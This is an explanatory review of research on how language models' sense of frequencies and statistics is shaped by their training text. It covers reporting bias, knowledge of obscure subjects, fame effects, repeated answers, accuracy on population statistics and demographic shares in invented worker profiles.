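Writers describing a person also tend to mention what seems unusual and leave out what they take to be the default. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, cite two photo captions, one calling a white girl "a little girl" and the other calling an Asian girl "an Asian girl". They counted such descriptions in 20 billion words of online news, where "Black" came before 1.6% of uses of "woman" and "white" before 0.48%. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about five to one, so if all these women were American, writers would be about 16 times as likely to call a Black woman "Black" as to call a white woman "white".

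The researchers took 28,500 sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man" and inserted words for race, sexuality, gender identity or disability. They measured how much each insertion raised the sentence's *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. They tested three older models on race and three newer ones, versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, on sexuality and gender identity.

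Every inserted word made the sentences harder to predict, but the effect was generally smaller in sentences about women than in sentences about men. The difference was especially large for "Asian". Adding a word also changes a sentence's length, which affects perplexity, but this matters less when comparing sentences about women and men that contain the same added word.

The evidence that models leave out the default is more mixed. The models gave "Black" and "white" the highest probabilities of any race words, so they didn't treat whiteness as something that goes unsaid. Those two words were also the most common race words in the news. The models treated neither "transgender" nor "cisgender" as more of a default than the other. They gave "asexual" a higher probability than "allosexual", which means not asexual. That fits the idea that models leave out the default, but it could also be because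 "allosexual" is a rare word.

None of this measures how the models would estimate population shares. A model that gives "Asian" a higher probability before "woman" than before "man" may only have learned when writers mention race, and would not necessarily estimate that most Asian people are female.

### Is a low probability evidence of a false belief?

A sentence can have a low probability because the event is rare, because people seldom mention it, or because the wording is odd. *Shades of Zero* (2025) separates improbable events, such as chilling a drink with snow, from impossible ones, such as chilling it with fire, and inconceivable ones, such as chilling it with "yesterday". People gave impossible and inconceivable events the same likelihood, essentially zero. If a model gives "yesterday" a lower probability than "fire", the difference comes from the stranger wording, not from misjudging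 how often either event happens.

Information about plausibility can also be present inside a model when its sentence probabilities don't show it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activity at the full stop of matched sentences, such as one possible and one impossible. They averaged the differences between the two records over many pairs to find a direction inside the model that separates the two categories, then used it to classify new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, such directions matched or beat sentence probabilities, including on misleading pairs from the same source as the guest and medication sentences.

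They also tried to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google.

| Someone is about to… | Prediction from internal activity | Prediction from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
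| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the internal method used three numbers per sentence and the other method used only one. Lepori and colleagues also fitted both methods to people's answers, so the result shows that the model's internal activity contains the information, but not how much the model relies on it. They offer only preliminary evidence that changing the activity along these directions changes what a model writes.

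Still, the results show that a low sentence probability is not enough to conclude that the model believes what the sentence describes is rare. A wrong estimate when asked, or a bad decision that depends on the frequency, would be better evidence of a mistaken belief. But sentence probabilities matter because they determine what a model writes, so its stories could contain too many murders even if it would give the correct murder rate when asked.

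### What has scale cured?

Scale mostly eliminated one error, choosing the wrong color for an object with only one typical color, and reduced errors about unlikely events, but it did not help with the misleading pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training. Performance improved on most comparisons, but on pairs like "guest" and "medication" it never rose above chance, and if anything, the larger models got slightly worse. This result is less alarming if the test mostly measures which words belong together, since a better predictor of text should also be better at judging that.

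Color may also be unusually easy to learn. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model trained on captioned images can learn "black" from one object and apply it to another. "Before" is harder to learn this way, because the moments before a game and before an exam look nothing alike. Color words are also common, and "black" appears in 3.2% of captions in LAION, a collection of web images. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions actually describe where things are in relation to each other, and another 0.1% describe what is absent.

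The researchers tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, trained at different scales. More computing power improved counting very slowly and barely helped with captions containing "not". On those captions, most of the versions with detailed scores chose correctly 11 to 13% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. These tests measure skill rather than beliefs about frequency, but the researchers propose the same cause, because more captions from the same kinds of writers leave out the same things.

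People can supply the missing information if asked. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under an existing dataset's ordinary instructions, only 2 captions mentioned what was absent. When the researchers asked for that information, 52 did.

Commercial models from 2024 did much better on some of these tests. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on spatial relations and 65% on captions with "not", though OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 22% on captions with "not". The models' developers don't publish the training data, so the high scores could come from scale, better captions or both.

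## Does fame distort what models believe about people, places and companies?

When a user asks a model to compare a famous company with an obscure one, the model may know little about the obscure company because few people have written about it. It may also overrate the famous one because many people have written about it. Researchers have measured the lack of knowledge many times since 2022. They have tested for overrating much less often, and the most direct test found a fairly small effect.

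### Counting the documents behind an answer

To test whether a model's knowledge depends on mentions, researchers need to know how many training documents are relevant to a question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program that recognizes the people, places and things named in a text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is crude, and when they checked 300 of these documents by hand, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention only one of the two names predicted accuracy less well, and didn't predict it at all for pairs that rarely appear together.

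BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were. Questions about rare things might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents the first time, but hardly changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong already. This is good evidence that the model's knowledge comes from those documents, but the experiment removed all of them at once, so it doesn't show how much each extra document helps.

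More text of the same kind would probably not fill the gaps, because a fact that is rare in one large text collection is usually rare in others. Across five such collections, the document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used Wikipedia page views as an easier-to-obtain measure of fame. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got only 19%. Increasing model size mainly improved accuracy on popular subjects.

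*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, explains why rare facts are hard to learn. Training adjusts the model slightly each time a fact appears, so a rare fact causes few adjustments, and later training on common facts can overwrite them. A model can also reduce its average error by predicting something generic, such as that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. That is a sensible guess about a stranger, but it is wrong about any obscure person who wasn't a peasant. According to the survey, knowledge may be rare because it concerns a neglected culture or a narrow specialty, exists mostly in a language with little online text, or is too recent or too old to appear often.

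### Is the knowledge missing or hard to reach?

Newer models know much more, but the gap hasn't closed. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models they fitted the formula

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Dividing 1.48 by 0.46 gives about 3.2, so making a model ten times larger improves the score as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. The number of works is only a stand-in for mentions in the training text, which the researchers couldn't count.

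DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. But across all 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works. For the best models, the problem may now be limited to very rare topics.

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the passage with it. They then asked ordinary questions about the same fact without the passage. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with popularity again measured by page views.

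| | Most popular fifth of pages | Least popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Most of the gap between popular and unpopular subjects therefore came from differences in recall. The passage may have helped the model guess some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. All the facts came from Wikipedia, so none was truly obscure.

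### Which places do models know least about?

Models tend to know less about poorer and less populous places. WorldBench, a 2024 test that *BRoverbs* (2025) describes, compares models' answers with World Bank figures for individual countries. Errors were more common for poorer countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. *ListQA* (2026) found that models did best on questions about the Americas and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia, though 78% of its questions concern North America, so the other continents' scores rest on far fewer questions. In *Big City Bias* (2024), models' errors about salaries, employers and commuting times were generally smaller for metropolitan areas with larger populations.

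None of this shows that models overrate rich countries or big cities, because a count of errors doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Doubling a poor country's income and halving it each count as one error.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, did look at the direction of models' errors. They described 2,000 places around the world to several models and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. Ratings of measurable things were good, with rank correlations of up to 0.84 with actual population density and 0.89 with temperature. But the models' ratings of residents' attractiveness, morality and intelligence also correlated, by up to 0.70, with infant survival, which the researchers used as a proxy for living standards. This is a clear bias against people in poor places. The researchers didn't measure how often or how unkindly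 people write about each place, so fame may not be the cause.

### Do models overrate the famous?

A direct test has to compare models' answers with true values and separate the effect of fame from that of size, since large things are often famous. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) did both in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten open models which of two cities has more people, which of two rivers is longer, and similar questions about university enrollment, stadium capacity and other quantities. They took the true values from Wikidata, a public database, and used page views to measure fame. The researchers then selected a set of pairs in which the larger thing was also the more famous one exactly half the time.

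On these pairs, the models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger thing was also the more famous. If a model is right 70% of the time overall, a ratio of 1.2 means about 76% accuracy when the larger thing is more famous and 64% when it is less famous. For every model, the order of the two names in the question had a bigger effect than fame. But the pairs came from the most-viewed cities, rivers and so on, so the effect of fame could be larger when one of the two is obscure.

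False beliefs about size don't explain most of these mistakes. When Lehmann and colleagues asked a model for each number separately, ranking the pair by those numbers was consistently more accurate than the model's direct choice. A model could give the right populations for two cities and still choose the famous one as larger. The researchers measured how far the stated numbers were from the truth but not in which direction, so the study can't show whether models overstate the populations of famous cities.

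Models can also favor famous names when the question isn't about size. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each multiple-choice question and its right answer the same but changed how famous the three wrong options were.

| | Right answer is the most famous | All wrong options are more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 58.7% |
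| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.0% |

The two stronger models lost about nine points, and the two small ones lost none. The researchers suggest that some world-famous names are easy to rule out. They also report more striking figures, including a correlation of −0.89 between being right and choosing a famous option, but these partly follow from the design. When every wrong option is more famous than the right one, even random guessing will look like a bias toward fame whenever the guess is wrong.

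There is better evidence that models learn how famous things are. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, products and works of art in the full training text of OLMo 3, about 7.4 trillion tokens. They asked the models which of two was more popular, and the larger model's rankings correlated at 0.80 with the mention counts. Half of the 2,000 were chosen for having very few mentions and half for having very many, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among the rarely mentioned half, the correlation was only 0.31. Mentions are a reasonable measure of popularity, so a model that follows them here isn't making a mistake, but it would be making one if it used the same ranking to judge which company treats its customers best.

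### When fame is a good clue

People use fame to judge size too, and it often works. The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer asked people which of two cities has more inhabitants. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), when people recognized only one of the two, they typically chose it 93% of the time. This shortcut, called the *recognition heuristic*, is reasonable for cities because newspapers mention large cities more often, and people tend to recognize the cities that are mentioned often.

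The reporting-rate formula shows when it will fail. City A gets more mentions than city B only if

population of A ÷ population of B > mentions per resident of B ÷ mentions per resident of A.

Suppose B is a resort with 50,000 residents and gets ten times as many mentions per resident as city A. If A has 2 million residents, it is 40 times as large as B and still gets four times as many mentions, so choosing the more famous city as the larger one gives the right answer. If A has 250,000 residents, B gets twice as many mentions, and the same method gives the wrong answer. The method works for cities because their populations differ enormously, but it fails for deaths from terrorism and heart disease because their reporting rates differ even more than their death counts do.

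Relying on fame is sensible when a model has nothing better to go on. Lehmann and colleagues found that the largest models they tested tended to follow their own numerical estimates when the two estimates were far apart, and to fall back on fame and other surface clues when their estimates were unreliable. The smallest models hardly made this distinction.

There is no general reason to expect better companies or hotels to get more mentions, since a large advertising budget or a scandal can also make a company famous.

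### Why do so many models name the same tree?

Different models tend to give the same examples even when they aren't asked to compare anything. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees and Toyota 94% of the car brands. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

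People also favor certain answers, but less strongly than the models do. In 20 categories that psychologists had also tested on American students, the top answer averaged 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students named oak as their first tree. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could.

These answers are concentrated, but that alone doesn't show that the models hold false beliefs. Any tree is a correct answer, and a model that always answers "oak" may still estimate correctly what share of trees are oaks. Parikh didn't test this.

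The models also don't simply choose the word that people write most often. Among the answers the models gave, the top one was also the word people write most often in only 14 of the 96 categories. People write "potato" more often than "carrot", but only 4 of the models' 828 vegetable answers were "potato". If the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have made up 12% of answers on average, instead of 63%.

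Post-training accounts for much of the concentration. Parikh tested one version of OLMo at each stage of its training, and the share of its answers that matched the other models' favorites rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after developers trained it on example responses. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer the question at all. Later stages changed little. The base model already ranked the eventual favorite first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, so training on examples mostly strengthened existing preferences.

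### Asking a model for advice

Naming a car brand is different from recommending one, and a user who gives a budget and a purpose gives the model more information to use. But when a request is vague, asking a second assistant may add little, since it is likely to give the same answers. Asking for something less obvious doesn't necessarily help either. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A traveler who asks for a little-known destination could likewise get the same suggestion as everyone else.

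Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that when a question has a measurable answer, it is better to ask for each option's number separately and then compare the numbers. Letting the models they tested reason before choosing also raised accuracy, by 5 to 9 percentage points. But the models sometimes chose an answer first and then produced numbers to support it, so separate questions are safer.

A user may have to name an obscure company or town, because a model can fail to mention it even when it can answer questions about it. Giving the model documents about it is even safer, since the model has probably learned least about such subjects.

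## How accurately do models state population statistics?

If an overweight 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and is always tired asks a model how likely she is to have diabetes, a good answer starts from the share of similar women who have it. Plečko and colleagues, who give this example, built a benchmark to test how accurately models state such shares. The models they tested, from 2025 or earlier, mostly did poorly.

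### Ten datasets and two ways of asking

The benchmark has 169 tasks made from ten American datasets. Seven are national surveys on subjects such as health, drug use, household finances and political views, and three are official figures on arrests, occupations and college degrees. In the 75 simpler tasks, a model must give the shares for groups that differ in one characteristic, such as the diabetes rate in each state. The 94 harder tasks consist of yes-or-no questions about groups that combine two to five characteristics, such as diabetes by age, education, sex, race and income.

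The researchers asked each question in two ways. One was the lettered question from the first section, which asks whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. They averaged the answer probabilities over different orders of the answers, because models can favor a particular letter. The other asked for the probability that a 16-year-old had used marijuana, with 22 options from 0% to 100%, mostly in five-point ranges. They took the model's top choice as its stated estimate.

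### How the score works

For each group, the benchmark adds up the gaps between the true shares and the model's shares. It then averages over the groups, giving larger groups more weight:

distance = Σ (size of group g as a share of the population) × Σ |true share of answer a in g − model's share of a in g|.

The score compares this distance with that of an uninformed guess:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ uninformed guess's distance).

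Negative scores count as 0, and a model gets 100 if its error is no larger than the survey's sampling error. The uninformed guess divides the probability evenly among the answers. Yes-or-no questions also have a second guess, which assigns every group the more common answer overall, and the benchmark uses whichever guess is closer to the truth.

In the marijuana example, the model's probabilities implied that 25% of 16-year-olds had used the drug. Suppose the true rate is 15%. The model is then 10 points too high on "yes" and 10 points too low on "no", so the distance is 0.2. Suppose the model also puts the rate at 55% for an equally large group of 40-year-olds, whose true rate is 35%. Their distance is 0.4, so the average across the two groups is 0.3.

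| | Age 16 | Age 40 | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 15% | 35% | 0 | 100 |
| The model | 25% | 55% | 0.3 | 40 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overall average for everyone | 25% | 25% | 0.2 | 60 |

In this invented case, the model has correctly learned that more of the 40-year-olds have used marijuana, but it still scores lower than guessing the overall average for every age.

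### Worse than the national average

These are the average scores of the best open models:

| | 75 simpler tasks | 94 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Stated estimates | 41 | 33 |

On average, the models did better than an uninformed guess, which would score 0. But negative scores count as 0, so the averages don't show how wrong the models were on their worst tasks.

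Plečko and colleagues also tested two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on 63 of the harder tasks. They asked only for stated estimates, because sampling enough answers would have cost at least a hundred times as much. Both models scored higher than the open ones. But always answering with the true overall average would have scored 46 on these tasks, and the researchers say every model would have scored close to 0 if they had used that score as the zero point. Web search and further training on the survey data helped little.

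The overall average is a demanding standard because a model has to know it before it can give it, so the models may still have learned something about differences between groups. But the comparison suggests that the woman with the diabetes question would have done about as well, or better, by looking up the national rate instead of asking one of these models for a rate specific to people like her.

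*Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models' predictions of how demographic groups answer surveys with a baseline that gives every group the same average answer. Models were more accurate than the baseline in only 7 of 164 comparisons, but they beat it in 134 on a separate measure, which scored the pattern of differences between groups. As in the marijuana example, their predictions often reflected some of the differences between groups but got the amounts wrong.

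Training against stereotypes could in principle make models evasive about sex and race, which 118 of Plečko and colleagues' tasks mention. Most models scored slightly better on the other 51 tasks, but the difference was too small to explain the low scores.

### Had the models memorized the tables?

Models did best on four of the ten datasets: arrests by sex and race, occupations by sex and race, degrees by sex, and census data on work, education and income. For the first three, the exact tables behind the questions are on government websites, so a model could have memorized them.

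Plečko and colleagues checked for memorization by measuring how well two models could predict the wording of each question. A model trained on a question should predict its wording easily, so if memorization explained the good results, the most predictable questions should have had the highest scores, but they didn't. This doesn't rule out that the models had memorized the tables behind the questions, because a model could learn a table from a government website without being trained on the benchmark's questions.

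These tasks may also be easier. The crime, occupation or degree is given, and the model estimates, for example, what share of people arrested for burglary are men. It doesn't have to estimate how common burglary is, so heavy news coverage of burglary need not distort the answer. A rule of thumb, such as that most people arrested for violent crimes are men, also helps a lot with these tasks. There is no equally familiar rule for the share of each income group that has high blood pressure.

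More recent models know many published statistics about rich countries. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked models the same 100 questions about national population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 got 66 to 79% of the British and American questions right in English. They got 28 or 29% of the Nigerian questions right, and no model got more than 31% of those right in any of the five languages tested.

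The researchers wrote similar English questions for all 54 African countries and tested one model on them. It got 98% right on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics, which suggests that the models' problem wasn't a general ignorance of Africa.

The Nigerian result partly reflects whether a model has learned one document, since 81 of the 100 answers come from a single survey report. The grading accepts rounding but counts any materially different figure as wrong. A model that was a few points off on every answer would therefore score 0, though it could do well on Plečko and colleagues' benchmark.

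Afolabi and colleagues argue that the gap can't be due to how prominent a country is online, because the United States is far more prominent than the United Kingdom and models did equally well on both. This is weak evidence, because both countries' statistics are plentiful online, and extra mentions may matter only for countries that are rarely mentioned.

### Statistics that nobody has published

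A model can't recall a statistic that nobody has calculated, so Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, calculated new ones from three datasets: an American health survey, job listings from Glassdoor and company records from PitchBook, which tracks investment. A program picked up to three conditions at random and calculated an average for the people, jobs or companies that met them. One result was the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The program kept an average only if enough records met the conditions and it differed from the overall figure by at least 5%.

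This produced 178 quantities. Nineteen are overall averages, which a model may well have seen, but few of the others are likely to have been published. A model with good general knowledge could still estimate them, for example by taking the average weight of American adults and adjusting it upward for people with diabetes.

Models had to give a probability distribution instead of a single number, by choosing one of three standard shapes and supplying its parameters. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 90 kilograms and a standard deviation of 3 would mean that people's average weight was probably about 90 kilograms and almost certainly between 84 and 96. The standard deviation represents the model's uncertainty about the average, not how much individual people's weights vary.

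The researchers compared these estimates with estimates based on a few real records drawn at random from the same group. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth.

| Real records in the comparison | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| Company records | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Job listings | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |

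Five records are not much evidence. If 15% of a group has a disease, five people chosen at random will include nobody with it 44% of the time. Yet most models' average error was no smaller than that of the five-record estimate, and some models did significantly worse. In the company data, adding records did not change how often the model beat the record-based estimate, probably because a few companies raise very large amounts, so an average based on 30 companies can still be far off.

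The models' estimates were more useful when combined with data. Starting from o4-mini's distribution and updating it with the real records gave a better estimate than the records alone in 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset and the number of records. This could help a researcher who can afford only a small survey.

The models were also miscalibrated. If a model is well calibrated, the true value falls in the lowest quarter of its distribution 25% of the time. For all the models it fell there more often, so they tended to overestimate. Narrower distributions tended to be more accurate in the health data, but not consistently in the other two datasets, so a model's confidence was not a reliable guide to its accuracy. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings made little difference.

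The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Why a stated number and a sample disagree

In Plečko and colleagues' results, stated estimates scored about twice as high as answer probabilities. As with the biased coin in the first section, a model that has learned the true rates may still give the most likely answer every time. In the marijuana example, it would answer "no" for both ages and score 0, the same as a model that has learned nothing about the rates. It could score 100 if asked to state the probabilities instead.

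This can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because post-training increases concentration but didn't substantially change the scores.

Raising a model's *temperature* makes less likely answers more common, but it doesn't solve the problem. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between options in stated proportions, it sometimes gave one option more than a million times the probability of the next most likely one. Turning that into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

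Models' answers still vary too little when the prompt describes an imaginary respondent. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an imaginary person's age, sex, race, education, income and party, and asked the same survey question 50 times. For 57% of person-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. Using the real respondents' characteristics did not reduce the error.

GPT-4o's stated distributions were more accurate than sampling simulated respondents even where the model's knowledge was poor. On the 25 questions for which its stated distributions were least accurate, their error was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the simulated respondents.

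The advantage of stated distributions over sampled answers depends on how developers trained the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) confirms this advantage for most general-purpose models but finds that models built to imitate human behavior tend to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating people's answers and last at stating their distribution.

Sampled answers can also be wrong in a way that concentration doesn't explain. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports on 28,800 depression questionnaires that four models filled in as members of different demographic groups. For every group with national figures for comparison, the simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a scale from 0 to 24. Most people score near the bottom of this scale, so always giving the most common answers would have made the scores too low. Perhaps being given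 a depression questionnaire led the models to answer as if the person were depressed.

Asking a model to write records for many people in one reply may avoid some of these problems, because it can take into account the records it has already written. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write health-survey records for Colorado and Mississippi, 75 at a time. Neither model was given real records or target figures.

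The study compared the models' results with the real survey using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average over 14 variables ranged from 0.022 to 0.046, depending on the model and state. Even a small divergence can reflect a large error, since putting a 10% rate at 20% gives a divergence of only 0.014. The models reproduced the balance of men and women almost perfectly and did well on exercise and flu vaccination. They did worst on health insurance, with an average divergence of 0.129, and both greatly underestimated how many people have no insurance. Diabetes was next worst, at 0.054.

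A model could state an accurate probability that has little to do with what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model what to do about the same patient. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about whether the patient is ill, its decision should give no further information about that. The decisions did give further information, so the stated probabilities left something out, but only a little for the strongest models. If one of those models states a wrong rate, that is reason to worry about its decisions too.

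### An earlier method that fed guesses back

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths tried to find GPT-4's implicit priors without asking it for statistics. They borrowed *iterated learning*, a method that psychologists use on people. The lifespan chain from the first section might begin with a man of 30. If GPT-4 predicts that he will live to 78, the next man's age is a random number between 1 and 78, say 61. If GPT-4 then predicts 82, the next age is a random number between 1 and 82, and so on.

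The random draw represents meeting a man at an arbitrary point in his life. Let h be a lifespan, d the age that the model sees, and h′ its next prediction. Suppose that the model's predictions are random draws from the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes, p(h′ | d). If the lifespans in one round follow the model's prior p(h), those in the next round will too:

Σ p(h) p(d | h) p(h′ | d) = Σ p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′),

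where the first sum runs over h and d and the second over d. Chains that start elsewhere move towards this distribution and then stay there.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 for each of six everyday quantities: men's lifespans, films' earnings and running times, the length of poems, baking times for cakes and the reigns of pharaohs. The answers for lifespans settled after about two rounds and those for film earnings after eleven. For all six quantities, GPT-4's most common values matched those from earlier experiments on people. The biggest difference was for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's predictions were more realistic.

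The researchers compared GPT-4's distributions with people's mainly by eye, from published graphs. Priors that match people's can also be inaccurate, as the pharaoh example shows, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate GPT-4's priors were.

The method can also produce a prior that the model doesn't have. In another experiment, Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin flips were heads, asked it to predict the number in 100 more flips, and used the prediction to generate the next 10 flips. The chains ended up near all heads or all tails, as if GPT-4 had a prior that most coins are completely biased.

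*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a model just repeats the proportion it sees, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next 10 flips, drawn from that prediction, might contain 8 heads, and the 10 after that might contain 9. Eventually a set of 10 comes up all heads or all tails, and the model predicts that same result from then on.

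Such a chain ends in a different place depending on where it starts, but a real prior should emerge from any starting point. Cui and Yu tested whether the chains of six other models ended in the same place regardless of where they started. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coins, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chains always settled around half heads. All six models passed on lifespans. The method therefore seems sound for lifespans, but each new use needs the same check.

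### Can the text be blamed for these errors?

These studies compare models' answers with real figures or with people's answers, but none counts how often the training text mentions the things in question. So on their own, they can't show that a wrong figure comes from the text.

Renda and colleagues found that models overestimated how much the average company raises. News coverage may well explain this, because large investments make the news and small ones usually don't. But the models also overestimated quantities in the health and salary data, where this explanation is less obvious. A general tendency to overestimate would produce the same pattern.

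Ignorance is another possible cause, since a model that is unsure how many people use heroin may simply keep its guess away from zero.

Researchers could separate these explanations using existing data by comparing things that are equally common but get different amounts of coverage, like causes B and C in the invented country. Plečko and colleagues' surveys cover conditions from asthma to hearing loss and could supply such pairs. Researchers would need a model with public training text, such as OLMo, to count mentions of each condition.

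## Do the workers that models invent match the workforce?

Occupations are one of the few subjects for which researchers have measured the world, the training text and the model. Governments publish the share of women in each job, and the developers of the OLMo models publish the text they trained them on. The results depend on the stage of training. An older base model mostly followed its training text, which underrepresents women in most jobs. Assistants, which have also had post-training, tend to overrepresent women among the workers they invent.

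### An audit of four assistants

For *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to generate profiles of US workers, such as a chef or an engineer. Each profile included a name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary. They requested every profile separately, so that a model couldn't balance one against another, and gave no instructions about diversity. They collected over 1.5 million profiles in 41 occupations and compared them with US labor statistics for 2023.

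A model can get the workforce wrong by overrepresenting one group in every job, or by exaggerating real differences between jobs. These invented numbers illustrate each error.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share of women | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Uniform shift of 10 points | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Exaggeration with a slope of 1.5 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The researchers separated the two errors by fitting a regression for each group:

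log(m / (1 − m)) = α + β(w − w₀).

Here m is the group's share of the invented workers in an occupation, w is its real share, and w₀ is its real share in the median occupation. The left side is the log-odds of m, which keeps every fitted share between 0 and 100%. In the median occupation w equals w₀, so α alone determines the fitted share. For women, GPT-4's α was −0.13, which gives a share of about 47%. Women's real share in that occupation is about 36%, so the shift is about 11 points. The researchers converted β into a slope that equals 1 when the invented shares rise as fast as the real ones, so a slope above 1 means the invented shares exaggerate the differences between occupations.

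### Results by race

The table pools all four models. Gaps and shifts are in percentage points.

| | Average gap | Shift in the median occupation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | 2.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | 3.10 |

Black workers were the most underrepresented group relative to their real numbers. They make up about 11% of real workers in the median occupation, but their fitted share among the invented workers is about 0.3%. The slope is low because Black workers were almost absent from most of the invented jobs, not because the models spread them more evenly across jobs than in reality. There were a few exceptions, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles.

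For Asian workers, large surpluses in a few jobs raise the average. The share of biologists who were Asian was 87 points too high in Mistral's output, and the share of librarians who were Asian was 82 points too high in DeepSeek's. But in the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek invented slightly too few Asian workers, and only Gemini invented too many.

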